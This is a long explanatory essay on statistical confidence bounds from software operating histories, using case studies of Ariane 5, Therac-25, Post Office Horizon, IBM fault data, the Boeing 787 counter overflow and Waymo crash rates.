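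This is a problem for operating histories, which tend to resemble the middle-heavy case. A well-run plant keeps its temperatures and pressures near the middle of their ranges, so it seldom runs the code that handles extremes. Test engineers can choose inputs that exercise every branch, but a supplier with only an operating history cannot. In the 2013 exchange, Bishop suggested that experience from several different profiles comes closer to such a test.

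### What the method needs to know

Bishop's method requires the supplier to have the source code, an estimate of the number of faults, and counts of how often each segment runs in the old and new uses. To get the counts for the new use, the supplier has to simulate that use or run the software in it. A customer who buys the software as a finished product may not have the code.

The method would also have missed the Ariane 5 fault. The conversion ran about as often on the new rocket as on the old one, so its ratio would have been close to 1, but the value being converted had changed. Bishop acknowledges that a segment's failure rate can change in this way while its execution rate stays the same, but assumes this does not happen.

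*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) gives a later method that does not need the code. It divides demands into classes, such as the different kinds of incident that should shut down a reactor. In the paper's example, a system has handled 3,000 demands without a failure, which gives a 95% bound of about 10⁻³ per demand. Only six of those demands, or 0.2%, came from the rarest class. If that class makes up 10.2% of demands in the new use, its share is 51 times larger, and the bound grows by the same factor to 0.051, as if the system had handled only about 59 demands. An exact calculation gives a bound of 0.040.

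The remedy requires fairly few extra tests. Another 300 failure-free tests of the rare class reduce the bound to 0.0022. Adding 300 to each of the five classes restores the original bound, even if the share of any class turns out to be ten percentage points higher than expected.

The same reasoning applies to operating hours. The factory controllers spent 0.1% of their time, or 17,500 hours, starting up or shutting down. At the reactor, the share is 10%, a hundred times higher. The 95% bound therefore rises from 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, which is too high even for SIL 1. The company can calculate this without knowing the invented failure rates in the first table.

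But this method assumes that the chance of failure within each class or mode stays the same. A reactor start-up may differ from a factory start-up, just as an Ariane 5 launch differed from an Ariane 4 launch. If an engineer had treated Ariane 5 flights as a separate class, the calculation would have given no useful bound, because there had been no earlier demands in that class. That result would have been correct, but to get it the engineer would first have had to recognise that the flights differed.

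### Showing that two uses match

The most direct evidence is a log of each input's lowest and highest values, compared with the values expected in the new use. For Ariane 5, the log would also have needed values calculated inside the program, because the horizontal bias was one of these. Lions recommended checking the range of every internal variable, identifying the code's assumptions about its inputs, and stating any restrictions on the equipment's use. A specification that gave the largest horizontal bias the unit could handle would have prompted someone to compare that limit with the new trajectory.

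The log should also record how often each value occurs, because ranges don't show this. Strigini and Littlewood warn against checking each input separately. Suppose high temperature and low coolant flow each occur 5% of the time at both the factory and the reactor. If they are independent at the factory, they occur together 0.25% of the time. If low flow causes the high temperature at the reactor, they may occur together 5% of the time, twenty times as often, even though the separate records for each input look the same at both sites.

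The order and spacing of inputs matter too. They are easiest to check when software reads all its sensors at fixed intervals, and harder to check when signals can interrupt the program at any moment, because a failure may require two signals to arrive almost together.

A standard statistical test, such as the chi-squared test, can detect differences between the logged values and those expected at the new site. Passing the test does not prove that the two match, especially for inputs too rare to appear in either sample.

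The supplier should record the time spent in each mode, including maintenance, restarts and recovery from faults, even if those hours do not count towards the claim. A list of interfaces should cover everything connected to the software and everything it might depend on indirectly, such as clocks, networks and power supplies. To find hidden dependencies, someone has to deliberately vary the conditions that never varied in the old use, as the assessors did with the GPS jammer.

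Collecting all this doesn't always take much work. Strigini and Littlewood report Musa's estimate that defining a profile takes about two person-months for a project with ten developers and 100,000 lines of code. It is much harder to reconstruct one years later from logs that recorded only hours and failures.

Logging should continue once the software is in its new use. Strigini and Littlewood recommend comparing the real profile with the assumed one, and Bishop suggests adjusting the bound if they differ. At the reactor, a few months of records would show whether start-ups and shutdowns take up 10% of the time, as assumed, or closer to 30%. At 30%, the bound would rise by a further factor of three.

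## Therac-25 and Post Office Horizon: failures missing from the record

Even if the old and new uses match exactly, the bounds depend on an accurate count of failures. Suppose a system fails r times per hour on average, and each failure has a probability d of reaching the record. Recorded failures then occur at a rate of dr, so the chance of a clean record over T hours is

exp(−drT).

Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% bound of

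r ≈ 3/(dT).

If the factories report one failure in ten, the 17.5 million hours from the five hundred controllers count as only 1.75 million. The bound rises from 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, moving it from the SIL 2 band to the SIL 1 band. The controllers no longer have enough hours even for SIL 1 under the stricter table in Annex D of IEC 61508.

The reporting rate can be much lower than that. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, cite US government auditors who found that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. If d is 0.01, every bound is a hundred times higher than it would be with full reporting.

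The formula assumes that all failures are equally likely to be recorded. But factory staff will notice if a controller stops, and may not notice if it reads 180°C when the vessel is at 190°C. If nobody ever notices a certain kind of failure, d is zero for that kind, and no amount of operation without recorded failures can put an upper bound on how often it happens.

### Estimating the reporting rate

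The fraction of failures that reach the record, d, is hard to calculate because nobody knows how many went unrecorded. Engineers can estimate it by causing some failures on purpose, where this is safe, and counting how many are recorded. If they introduce 20 wrong readings and the manufacturer hears about 12, d is about 0.6, although with so few trials it could plausibly be as low as 0.39. The estimate applies only to failures like the ones the engineers chose.

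An audit avoids that problem by looking for real failures. The auditor picks a random sample of operating time, checks the controllers' readings against separate instruments, and counts how many of the failures found were already in the record. This takes a lot of work, and if failures are rare, the sample may not contain any.

The manufacturer can also estimate the total number of failures by comparing two independent sources, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. Suppose the factories' maintenance logs contain 40 failures, the controllers' automatic diagnostics contain 30, and 12 appear in both. The logs contain 12 of the 30 failures in the diagnostics, so d for the logs is about 0.4 and the total is about 40/0.4, or 100. Together the two sources record 58 separate failures, which leaves about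 42 that neither recorded.

This estimate works only if the two sources miss failures independently. Both will probably miss a failure with no visible symptoms, which would make the true d lower than the estimate. A clean record also has no failures to match, so the manufacturer would have to use minor faults instead and assume that people report dangerous ones at least as often.

### The Therac-25

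The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Hospitals installed only eleven, but Leveson and Turner describe six patients who received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Three of the patients died from complications of the overdoses.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. For electrons, magnets spread a fairly weak beam over the treatment area. For X-rays, a beam about 100 times stronger hit a target and passed through a filter that absorbed much of it. A turntable moved the right equipment into place. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive a huge dose. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. AECL left many of these safeguards out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

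A single programmer developed the Therac-25 software from that of the Therac-6, begun in 1972, and AECL also borrowed routines from the Therac-20. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded any remaining software errors, partly because use in the field had supposedly reduced them. It gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ for the computer selecting the wrong energy and 4 × 10⁻⁹ for the wrong mode, but did not justify either figure. AECL's quality assurance manager later told users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, then explained that this meant 2,700 hours of use. If no failures occurred in that time, it would support an upper bound of about 10⁻³ failures per hour.

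The Therac-20's software had the same fault that caused two of the later Therac-25 accidents. If an operator entered the wrong mode and corrected it within about eight seconds, the software could miss the correction and set up the beam for one mode and the turntable for the other. When this happened on the Therac-20, hardware interlocks kept the beam off. At the University of Chicago, fuses blew and breakers tripped up to three times a week whenever a new class of students began using the machine, and then the problem stopped for months. The physicist Frank Borger traced it to the software only after hearing about the Therac-25 accidents. The lack of injuries on the Therac-20 was good evidence that its interlocks worked, but AECL had reused the software in the Therac-25 without them.

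### How AECL responded to complaints

In June 1985, a patient in Marietta, Georgia, told the technician that the Therac-25 had burned her. The hospital's physicist asked the manufacturer, AECL, whether the machine could produce an electron beam without spreading it, and AECL's engineers said it could not. The company later said that nobody had reported the accident to it at the time, although the physicist had asked "some rather odd questions".

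Seven weeks later, a machine in Hamilton, Ontario, repeatedly paused and displayed "no dose". Each time, the operator pressed the key to proceed, as operators normally did. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with a typical treatment dose of about 200. AECL could not reproduce the failure, but suspected one of the switches that sensed the turntable's position. AECL changed how the machine read the switches and claimed to have made the system safer by "at least five orders of magnitude".

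In December, a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn. AECL told the hospital that the Therac-25 could not have caused it and that there had apparently been no similar injuries, although AECL had investigated the Hamilton overdose only months earlier. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the claimed safety improvement was one reason the staff had not suspected an overdose.

The next overdose happened in March 1986 at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, that had treated more than 500 patients with its Therac-25 over two years. The machine displayed a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 requested, because the intense beam had overwhelmed its detectors. An automatic log would therefore have recorded an underdose. The operator was used to minor malfunctions, and a therapist at another clinic reported that on some days staff attributed about 40 malfunctions to underdoses.

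AECL's engineers spent a day testing the Tyler machine but could not reproduce the problem. According to the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, they said they knew of no other overexposures. The hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April, and it overdosed another patient four days later. Hager and the operator then worked out that the failure depended on how fast she typed.

A different fault caused the last overdose, again in Yakima. A counter returned to zero on every 256th pass through part of the program, and the software then skipped its check of the turntable. AECL's later safety analysis used a single failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour for all software events and justified it by the software's historical performance. Leveson and Turner object that one rate cannot fit every kind of software error. The history was also a poor basis for any rate, because AECL had repeatedly told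 hospitals that overdoses were impossible.

### Post Office Horizon

AECL mostly blamed hardware or insisted that nothing had happened, while the British Post Office blamed the people using Horizon, its branch accounting system, supplied by Fujitsu. The Post Office expected the subpostmasters who ran the branches to make up any shortfall Horizon showed. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of offences such as theft and false accounting on the basis of Horizon data.

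At the 2010 trial of Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, the prosecution argued that Horizon was a tried and tested system that thousands of branches had used for years. The jury convicted Misra, and the Court of Appeal overturned the conviction in 2021. When 555 subpostmasters sued the Post Office, its barrister argued that Horizon was "robust", meaning that the risk of it causing shortfalls was suitably low. Ladkin (2020) points out in *Robustness of software* that the word has a different meaning in computing.

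A low failure rate is weak evidence about the cause of any particular shortfall. Suppose a system handles two billion transactions a year and gets one in ten million wrong. It is extremely reliable by ordinary standards, but still makes 200 errors a year. Courts see cases from branches where the money did not add up, which is where the errors would be, rather than a random sample of transactions.

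*The Law Commission presumption concerning the dependability of computer evidence* (Ladkin, Littlewood and colleagues, 2020) suggests comparing how often computers and people have caused the same kind of problem. If software causes 20 shortfalls a year and people cause 60, the chance that software caused a given shortfall is 20/80, or 25%, before considering any other evidence. But this requires correct records of what caused the earlier shortfalls. If investigators recognise only two of the 20 software failures and blame people for the rest, the estimate falls to 2/80, or 2.5%, which makes the next subpostmaster accused look more likely to be guilty.

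### What Fujitsu's records contained

The judge and expert witnesses identified faults using Fujitsu's log of known errors and its separate records of how staff investigated them. The High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) lists 29 faults, including "phantom transactions" that no subpostmaster had caused. Defendants in the earlier prosecutions had no such evidence and, as Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* explains, no effective way to challenge the system.

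Some of the people responsible for Horizon knew about its faults. In 2010, Post Office and Fujitsu staff met to discuss one fault, and the meeting notes include a warning that publicity could help branches blame Horizon for other discrepancies. Another fault, the Dalmellington bug, could duplicate entries in a branch's accounts. According to a campaigner quoted by Computer Weekly, this had already happened several times and a fix was still about six months away.

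The public inquiry led by Wyn Williams published the first volume of its report in July 2025. It found that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors, while the Post Office maintained the fiction that Horizon's data were always accurate.

According to the *Note on Potential Appeal of Horizon Judgment* (2019), the High Court judge accepted that the version of Horizon in use by 2019 was "relatively robust" but strongly criticised earlier ones. A good record for the newer software would not have been evidence about the software a subpostmaster had used ten years before.

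### The English rule on computer evidence

Until 1999, anyone in England and Wales who wanted to use a computer record as evidence had to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended dropping this requirement. It cited a remark by the legal scholar Colin Tapper that most computer error is either immediately detectable or comes from wrong data entry. This is close to assuming that d is 1 for software failures and that users caused the remaining errors.

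Ladkin and colleagues give several counterexamples. Intel's Pentium processor had an arithmetic fault that apparently nobody outside the company noticed until a mathematician compared results from different machines. In a Welsh case, prosecutors accused nurses of falsifying patient records because their notes did not match the data on a hospital computer. The trial collapsed when a technician from the manufacturer admitted what had caused the discrepancies.

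Since Parliament repealed the old requirement, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence otherwise. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on this rule in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). That December, Thimbleby (2025) was still arguing for reform in *A framework to update the Common Law presumption*.

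Ladkin and colleagues propose that courts assume all software has faults and ask how likely it is that an error affected the evidence in question. They do not want to restore the old requirement, because nobody can prove that a large commercial system always works correctly. Courts would instead look at the system's error logs and the kind of evidence involved. An error could easily produce one wrong number but is unlikely to produce a long, coherent exchange of emails. This seems a sensible compromise, though it depends on the owner keeping good logs and disclosing them. Ladkin and colleagues note that a badly engineered system may also be bad at recording its own failures.

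### Getting failures into the record

Aviation and other industries have developed remedies for most of these problems.

| Why the failure is missing | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A backup masked it | The Therac-20's interlocks | Record every time a backup acts, and test each layer of protection separately |
| People tolerated it as a glitch | The Therac-25's frequent pauses | Analyse data from routine operation, as airlines do with flight data, without waiting for a complaint |
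| Someone blamed the user | Horizon shortfalls | Protect people who report problems, and have an independent body investigate |
| Nobody could reproduce it | The first Tyler overdose | Keep detailed recordings, and track parts that repeatedly come back with no fault found |
| Someone knew but did not tell others | Horizon's known errors | Require manufacturers and operators to report failures, and share the reports with users |

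Some of these remedies work only with independent measurements. More detailed recordings from the Therac-25's own detectors, for example, would still have shown an underdose. Proof tests in a process plant avoid this problem by applying a known pressure and checking the response.

People are less likely to report a problem if they expect to be blamed, so protecting those who report is important. In the United States, NASA runs a confidential reporting system for aviation, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. Such protections would have helped little at the Post Office, where subpostmasters were already reporting shortfalls but needed somebody independent to investigate the software.

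Mandatory reporting also has to cover the people who see the failures. When the Therac-25 accidents began, US law required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries. Congress extended the duty to hospitals in 1990. Leveson and Turner also describe a US Air Force rule requiring contractors building space systems to give users a record of safety-related failures and the contractor's response, including failures from earlier missions and similar systems.

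In a closed-loop system, often called FRACAS (failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system), someone opens a record for every failure, engineers find and correct the cause, and a reviewer closes the record only after checking that the correction works. Under such a system, the first call from Marietta would have opened a record. The Hamilton record would have stayed open, because AECL had never confirmed that the switch was responsible.

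The final check, after a fault has been corrected, is easy to neglect. When AECL sent the FDA test results for its correction to the editing fault, a reviewer noticed that they showed the opposite of what the company claimed. AECL said that a technician had filled in the form incorrectly. Fujitsu's investigation records usually stopped once the developers had finished their work, so they were unlikely to show whether anyone had compensated the branches.

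Better reporting makes a supplier's record look worse. Suppose two suppliers each have 20 million hours of operation. The first catches 90% of failures and has recorded two, while the second catches 10% and has recorded none. Using the multiplier of 6.30 for two failures, the first supplier's 95% bound is 6.30 ÷ 18 million, or 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The second supplier's is 3 ÷ 2 million, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, more than four times as high. An assessor who compared only recorded failures would wrongly choose the second supplier.

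## IBM software and the Boeing 787: adding up hours from many copies

A single unit would take almost 2,300 years to run for 20 million hours, so each of those suppliers must have added up the hours from many units. Analog Devices lists this among the problems with proven-in-use claims, and asks whether 1,000 items running for 1,000 hours each is the same as one item running for a million hours.

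If every unit has the same constant failure rate r, they are. Each unit has a probability exp(−1,000r) of getting through its 1,000 hours, so the chance that all 1,000 units do so is

[exp(−1,000r)]¹⁰⁰⁰ = exp(−1,000,000r),

which is also the chance that one unit runs for a million hours without a failure.

As with any failure-free record, the failure rate must be constant and all the units must be the same version of the product. The units must also receive independent inputs, since 1,000 units that all read the same sensor receive only one stream of inputs.

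If the failure rate differs from site to site, a failure-free record limits only the average. For the five hundred factory controllers, the 95% bound of 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour means one failure in about 670 years of running. The record would be just as likely if 499 controllers never failed and the last one failed about once every 16 months as if all of them failed at the bound, and the chemical company's reactor might be a site like that last one.

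### Identical copies and varied inputs

Unlike 500 capacitors, which each have their own small flaws, 500 copies of a program have exactly the same faults. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* notes that software that fails on an input will always fail on it. Running 500 copies on the same inputs would therefore provide no more evidence about the software than running one. Extra copies, like extra sessions with one AI model, are useful because they receive different inputs.

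A supplier can strengthen a claim by showing that its customers use the product in different ways. Analog Devices suggests telling the assessor if a component is used in ten different applications, because ten teams have validated it and it has received more combinations of inputs. Bishop and Bloomfield thought the assumptions behind their fault-based bound were most likely to hold for simple, mass-produced software, whose inputs average out over many applications.

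*Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) reports that IBM's Wheelwriter typewriter had 63,000 lines of code and that millions of people had used it for more than six years without reporting a software failure. If a million machines each ran for 500 hours a year, they accumulated 3 billion hours in six years, enough for a 95% upper confidence bound of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour.

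That bound depends on users having reported every failure. A typist who saw a wrong letter might well have thought they had hit the wrong key. If IBM heard about one failure in a hundred, the bound would be 10⁻⁷. Cobb and Mills were also promoting the development methods they credit for the result.

### Adams's study of IBM software

In 1984 Edward Adams published *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products*, a study of nine widely used IBM products, including the MVS operating system. According to Ladkin's *Taking Software Seriously* (2005), the data were design errors that customers reported from 1975 to 1980. Adams assumed that each fault caused failures at random at its own rate, and estimated how the rates were distributed.

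The first three columns of the table give Cobb and Mills's summary of the results, averaged over the nine products. The last two columns show the same times applied to the factory controllers.

| Average wait for one user to see the fault | Share of faults | Share of failures a typical user sees | Chance that one copy reveals the fault in four years | Chance that 500 copies reveal it in four years |
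|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% | 0.08% | 33% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% | 0.25% | 72% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 98% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% | 2.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% | 7.7% | Over 99.9% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% | 22% | Over 99.9% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% | 55% | Over 99.9% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% | 92% | Over 99.9% |

A third of the faults were so rare that a single user would wait an average of 5,000 years to see any particular one. The two rarest classes contained 61.6% of the faults but caused 2.9% of the failures, while the two most common contained 1.4% of the faults and caused 53.7% of the failures. The pattern was similar across the nine products, with between 31% and 34% of each product's faults in the rarest class.

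Suppose the controllers' software had 100 faults distributed in this way. In four years, a factory with one controller would see about two of them, while about 69 would appear across all 500 controllers. Pooling is therefore an effective way to find rare faults, provided that customers report them and the supplier collects the reports.

The other 31 faults would still be in every copy. If engineers corrected the 69 perfectly, the software's failure rate would fall from about 10⁻⁴ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, within the SIL 1 band. The new rate is a little over half of Bishop and Bloomfield's worst-case bound for 100 faults and the same number of hours.

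The real proportion of rare faults may be higher, because the data could not include faults that no customer had reported. Large IBM products from the 1970s may also be a poor guide to a small industrial controller. But *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016) also assumes that many faults have low failure rates and few have high ones, and it cites a NASA study that documented this pattern.

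Ladkin argues that statistical testing can find only faults that cause a failure at least once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. In Adams's data, only the two classes of fault that cause failures most often meet this limit, and they account for just over half of failures. Ladkin instead concludes that testing can find the faults behind at most two-thirds of failures, because a third of the faults were much rarer than the limit. This confuses the share of faults with the share of failures, since the rarest third of faults caused less than 1% of failures.

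For the same reason, the number of known faults is a poor guide to how reliable a product will be. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, describe a study of two releases of a major commercial system. Almost all the faults that engineers found before release were in parts of the program that later had almost no faults in operation. Fenton and Neil suggest that the engineers may have tested those parts more thoroughly.

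Adams wanted to know when customers should install corrections for faults that had not yet affected them. For most faults found after the software had been in use for hundreds of months, the typical customer was better off waiting, since a correction could introduce new errors. Waiting is sensible for customers, but it makes pooling hours harder because the supplier soon has many slightly different versions in service.

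The conditions that reveal faults can also change as a product ages. Chillarege and Bassin (1995), in *Software Triggers as a Function of Time*, followed a large IBM operating system for two years after release and found that the mix of conditions that turned faults into failures changed. Operating hours from the first few months may therefore be a poor guide to later use, even if the code stays the same.

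### The Boeing 787's 248-day counter

Some faults appear only after a single copy has run for a long time without a restart. In a directive published in the Federal Register (2015), the FAA ordered airlines to switch off all electrical power on their Boeing 787s at least once every 120 days. Each of the aircraft's four main generator control units, which manage the generators on the engines, had a software counter that overflowed after 248 days of continuous power and put the unit into a failsafe mode.

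If all four units had been switched on together, they would do this at the same moment, and the aircraft would lose all its alternating-current power, even in flight. The FAA warned that the pilots could lose control, and it issued the directive without the usual period for public comment.

The directive does not give the size of the counter, but the 248 days match a common design. A signed 32-bit integer overflows when it reaches 2³¹. If the counter goes up by one every hundredth of a second, this takes

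2³¹ ÷ 100 = 21,474,836 seconds ≈ 248.55 days.

Boeing found the problem in laboratory testing. Ordinary service might never have revealed it, because airliners rarely stay powered for eight months without a break, according to a Flightglobal report quoted in the forum thread *Boeing 787 integer overflow bug*. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, always powered except for a brief shutdown every 120 days, would accumulate about 26 million hours in three years without this failure. The zero-failure rule would then give a 95% bound of 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, yet any of these aircraft would be certain to fail if left powered on for 249 days.

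Adding more aircraft that restart every 120 days would not help, because every run would still end before the counter reached its limit. Leaving one control unit on in a laboratory for 249 days is a better test for this fault. Engineers who knew about the counter could have tested it in minutes by starting it just below its limit.

The fault also defeated the aircraft's redundancy. Shutting down one faulty generator is safe because the others can supply the power. If four units each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a flight, the chance of all four failing would be 10⁻¹². But when the units have the same counter and start together, the chance that all four overflow is the same as the chance that one does. Starting them a day apart would have separated the failures by a day. Similarly, the two inertial units on Ariane 5 failed almost together because both ran the same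 software on the same flight.

The FAA estimated that each shutdown would take one hour of work and cost $85, and that the directive affected 28 aircraft registered in the United States. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced the order with a requirement to install new software in the control units.

A supplier that pools hours should therefore also report how long each copy ran between restarts. If none of the factory controllers ran for more than 90 days at a time, their 17.5 million hours are no evidence about what happens on day 91. Calendar dates cause a similar problem. The controllers have 2,000 years of running time between them, but that time covers only four years of dates. If their software cannot handle some future date, all 500 may fail on the same day.

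### Correcting for similar experience at one site

Weaker similarities also reduce the value of pooled experience. A factory tends to have the same kinds of incident repeatedly, so its hundredth emergency shutdown provides less new evidence than the first shutdown at another factory.

Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people in one village. They measure it with the design effect, which *Old and new cluster designs in emergency field surveys* defines as the variance of an estimate from grouped data divided by the variance it would have had with simple random sampling. For m uses at each site it is

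1 + (m − 1)c,

where c is the correlation between the outcomes of two uses at the same site. Dividing the number of uses by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If c is zero, every use counts in full. If c is one, all the uses at a site have the same outcome, so they count as a single use. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* applies the same correction to counts of events, which are closer to failures over a period of hours.

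Suppose the controllers have handled 3,000 emergency shutdowns without a failure, 150 at each of 20 factories.

| Correlation c | Design effect | Effective number of demands | 95% bound on the probability of failure per demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 2.49 | 1,205 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 15.9 | 189 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 150 | 20 | 0.14 |

A correlation of 0.1 is enough to move the bound from the edge of the SIL 3 band to the SIL 1 band. It implies a strong connection between failures, since with an average failure probability of 0.001, a factory that has just had one failure has about a 10% chance of another on its next demand. Such a correlation is plausible for software because a factory that has produced the inputs that trigger a failure may well produce them again.

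These bounds are only approximate when failures are very rare, because the design effect corrects the variance of an estimate, and the variance alone does not determine the probability of a record with no failures. *Accurate Confidence Intervals for Proportion in Studies With Clustered Binary Outcome* (2020) notes that the usual methods for grouped data often perform badly when the true proportion is close to zero. The standard survey method has similar trouble with small proportions, so Franco, Little and colleagues (2018) tested several alternatives that use the effective sample size.

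The size of the error depends on how the failures are spread among the factories. Suppose c is 0.1, most factories never have a failure, and a few have failures on about a tenth of their demands. A direct calculation then gives a bound of 0.016, the same as in the table. If the failure probability instead varies smoothly between factories, following a beta distribution with the same correlation, the bound is about 0.006. Both are well above the 0.001 obtained by treating all 3,000 demands as independent.

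A record with no failures can't be used to estimate c, so the supplier has to take a value from minor faults or similar products and check how much the result depends on it. The choice matters less when the experience comes from more sites. If the 3,000 shutdowns had come from 300 factories with ten each, a correlation of 0.1 would give a design effect of only 1.9 and a bound of 0.0019.

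## Driverless taxis: a safety record built from road miles

Operators of driverless taxis also pool experience from many copies of one program, but they measure it in miles instead of hours. Much of a driverless car's software learns its behavior from data, so an assessor can't check it line by line against a written specification. Its operating history therefore matters more than it did for the factory controllers. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, probably has the fullest public operating history for any machine-learning system that can kill people. It recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November 2026 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

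### How many miles would be enough?

In 2016 two researchers at the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If each mile counts as one demand, the zero-failure rule at 95% confidence requires

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

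A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

It takes much longer to show that the cars are better than people. Let H be the human rate and λ the cars' true rate. Over n miles the cars have about λn deaths, and chance moves that number up or down by about √(λn). To be 95% confident that λ is below H, the gap between Hn and λn has to be at least 1.645 times √(λn), which gives

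n = λ × [1.645/(H − λ)]².

If the cars are 20% safer than people, the test requires about 5 billion miles of driving. The cars would have about 43 deaths over that distance, and human drivers about 54. Even at that distance, the test has only an even chance of detecting the improvement. Raising that chance to 80% takes 11 billion miles, or more than 500 years for a fleet of a hundred cars.

Kalra and Paddock concluded in their RAND report that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before release. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied on a mailing list that it might be better to count crashes instead of deaths. Seat belts and airbags stop many crashes from becoming fatal, and driverless cars will still have them. By Bishop's reading of RAND's graph, about a million miles would then be enough. The argument works if driverless cars have the same mix of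 mild and severe crashes as human drivers, which nobody knew in 2016.

### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside a benchmark for human drivers in the same places. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The crash counts in the table are calculated from the reductions that Waymo reports, and the 95% intervals are calculated from those counts using the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses.

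| Outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo crashes per million miles, with 95% interval | Human rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 (0.002 to 0.03) | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 3.77 | 82% |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. Even the upper end of the interval for serious crashes is less than a sixth of the human rate.

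The improvement varies by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles where human drivers would have had 404. In front-to-rear crashes, they had 88 against an expected 169, a reduction of only 48%. The figures include crashes regardless of fault, and a cautious car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

Earlier studies in peer-reviewed journals found similar results. At 7.1 million miles, Waymo's researchers reported 80% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, according to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. The injury figure has hardly changed while the mileage has grown almost fortyfold, which would be surprising if the first result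 had been luck.

### Is the human benchmark fair?

Crash rates depend heavily on where people drive. The human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would be a poor benchmark for either city. Waymo instead bases its benchmarks on police records from the counties where it operates and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Crashes are more frequent late at night, but Waymo does not adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

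Waymo also raises the human injury crash rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%, so the conclusion does not depend on it. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are in those comparisons.

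The count of serious crashes is more fragile because it is so small. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case unknown if it cannot get the report in time. If two unknown cases turned out to be serious, the count would rise from three to five and the reduction would fall from 95% to 91%.

The benchmark covers everyone on the road, including drunk drivers and people in old cars with poor brakes, so someone choosing between a Waymo and a sober taxi driver in a new car would want a different comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which the insurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the general population. Compared with recent cars with modern safety features,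 it had 86% and 90% fewer. The age of the cars therefore explains very little of the gap, but no comparable figures exist for sober drivers alone.

Waymo or its partners produced most of this evidence. Hawkins, a transport journalist, reported in 2026 that some safety advocates considered the company's data incomplete. Outsiders can at least repeat the calculations, because Waymo publishes its mileage and the identification number of each crash report. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* uses a more independent method, comparing the mix of crash types across all the companies that report to the regulator. Its results agree with Waymo's on which types have fallen most, but it doesn't use mileage, so it cannot confirm how far the rates have fallen.

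### What the miles show about deaths

The 271.3 million miles almost match the distance in RAND's first calculation, but that calculation applies only to a record with no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The Waymo was not at fault, but the human death rate also includes deaths in crashes that one of the drivers could not have avoided.

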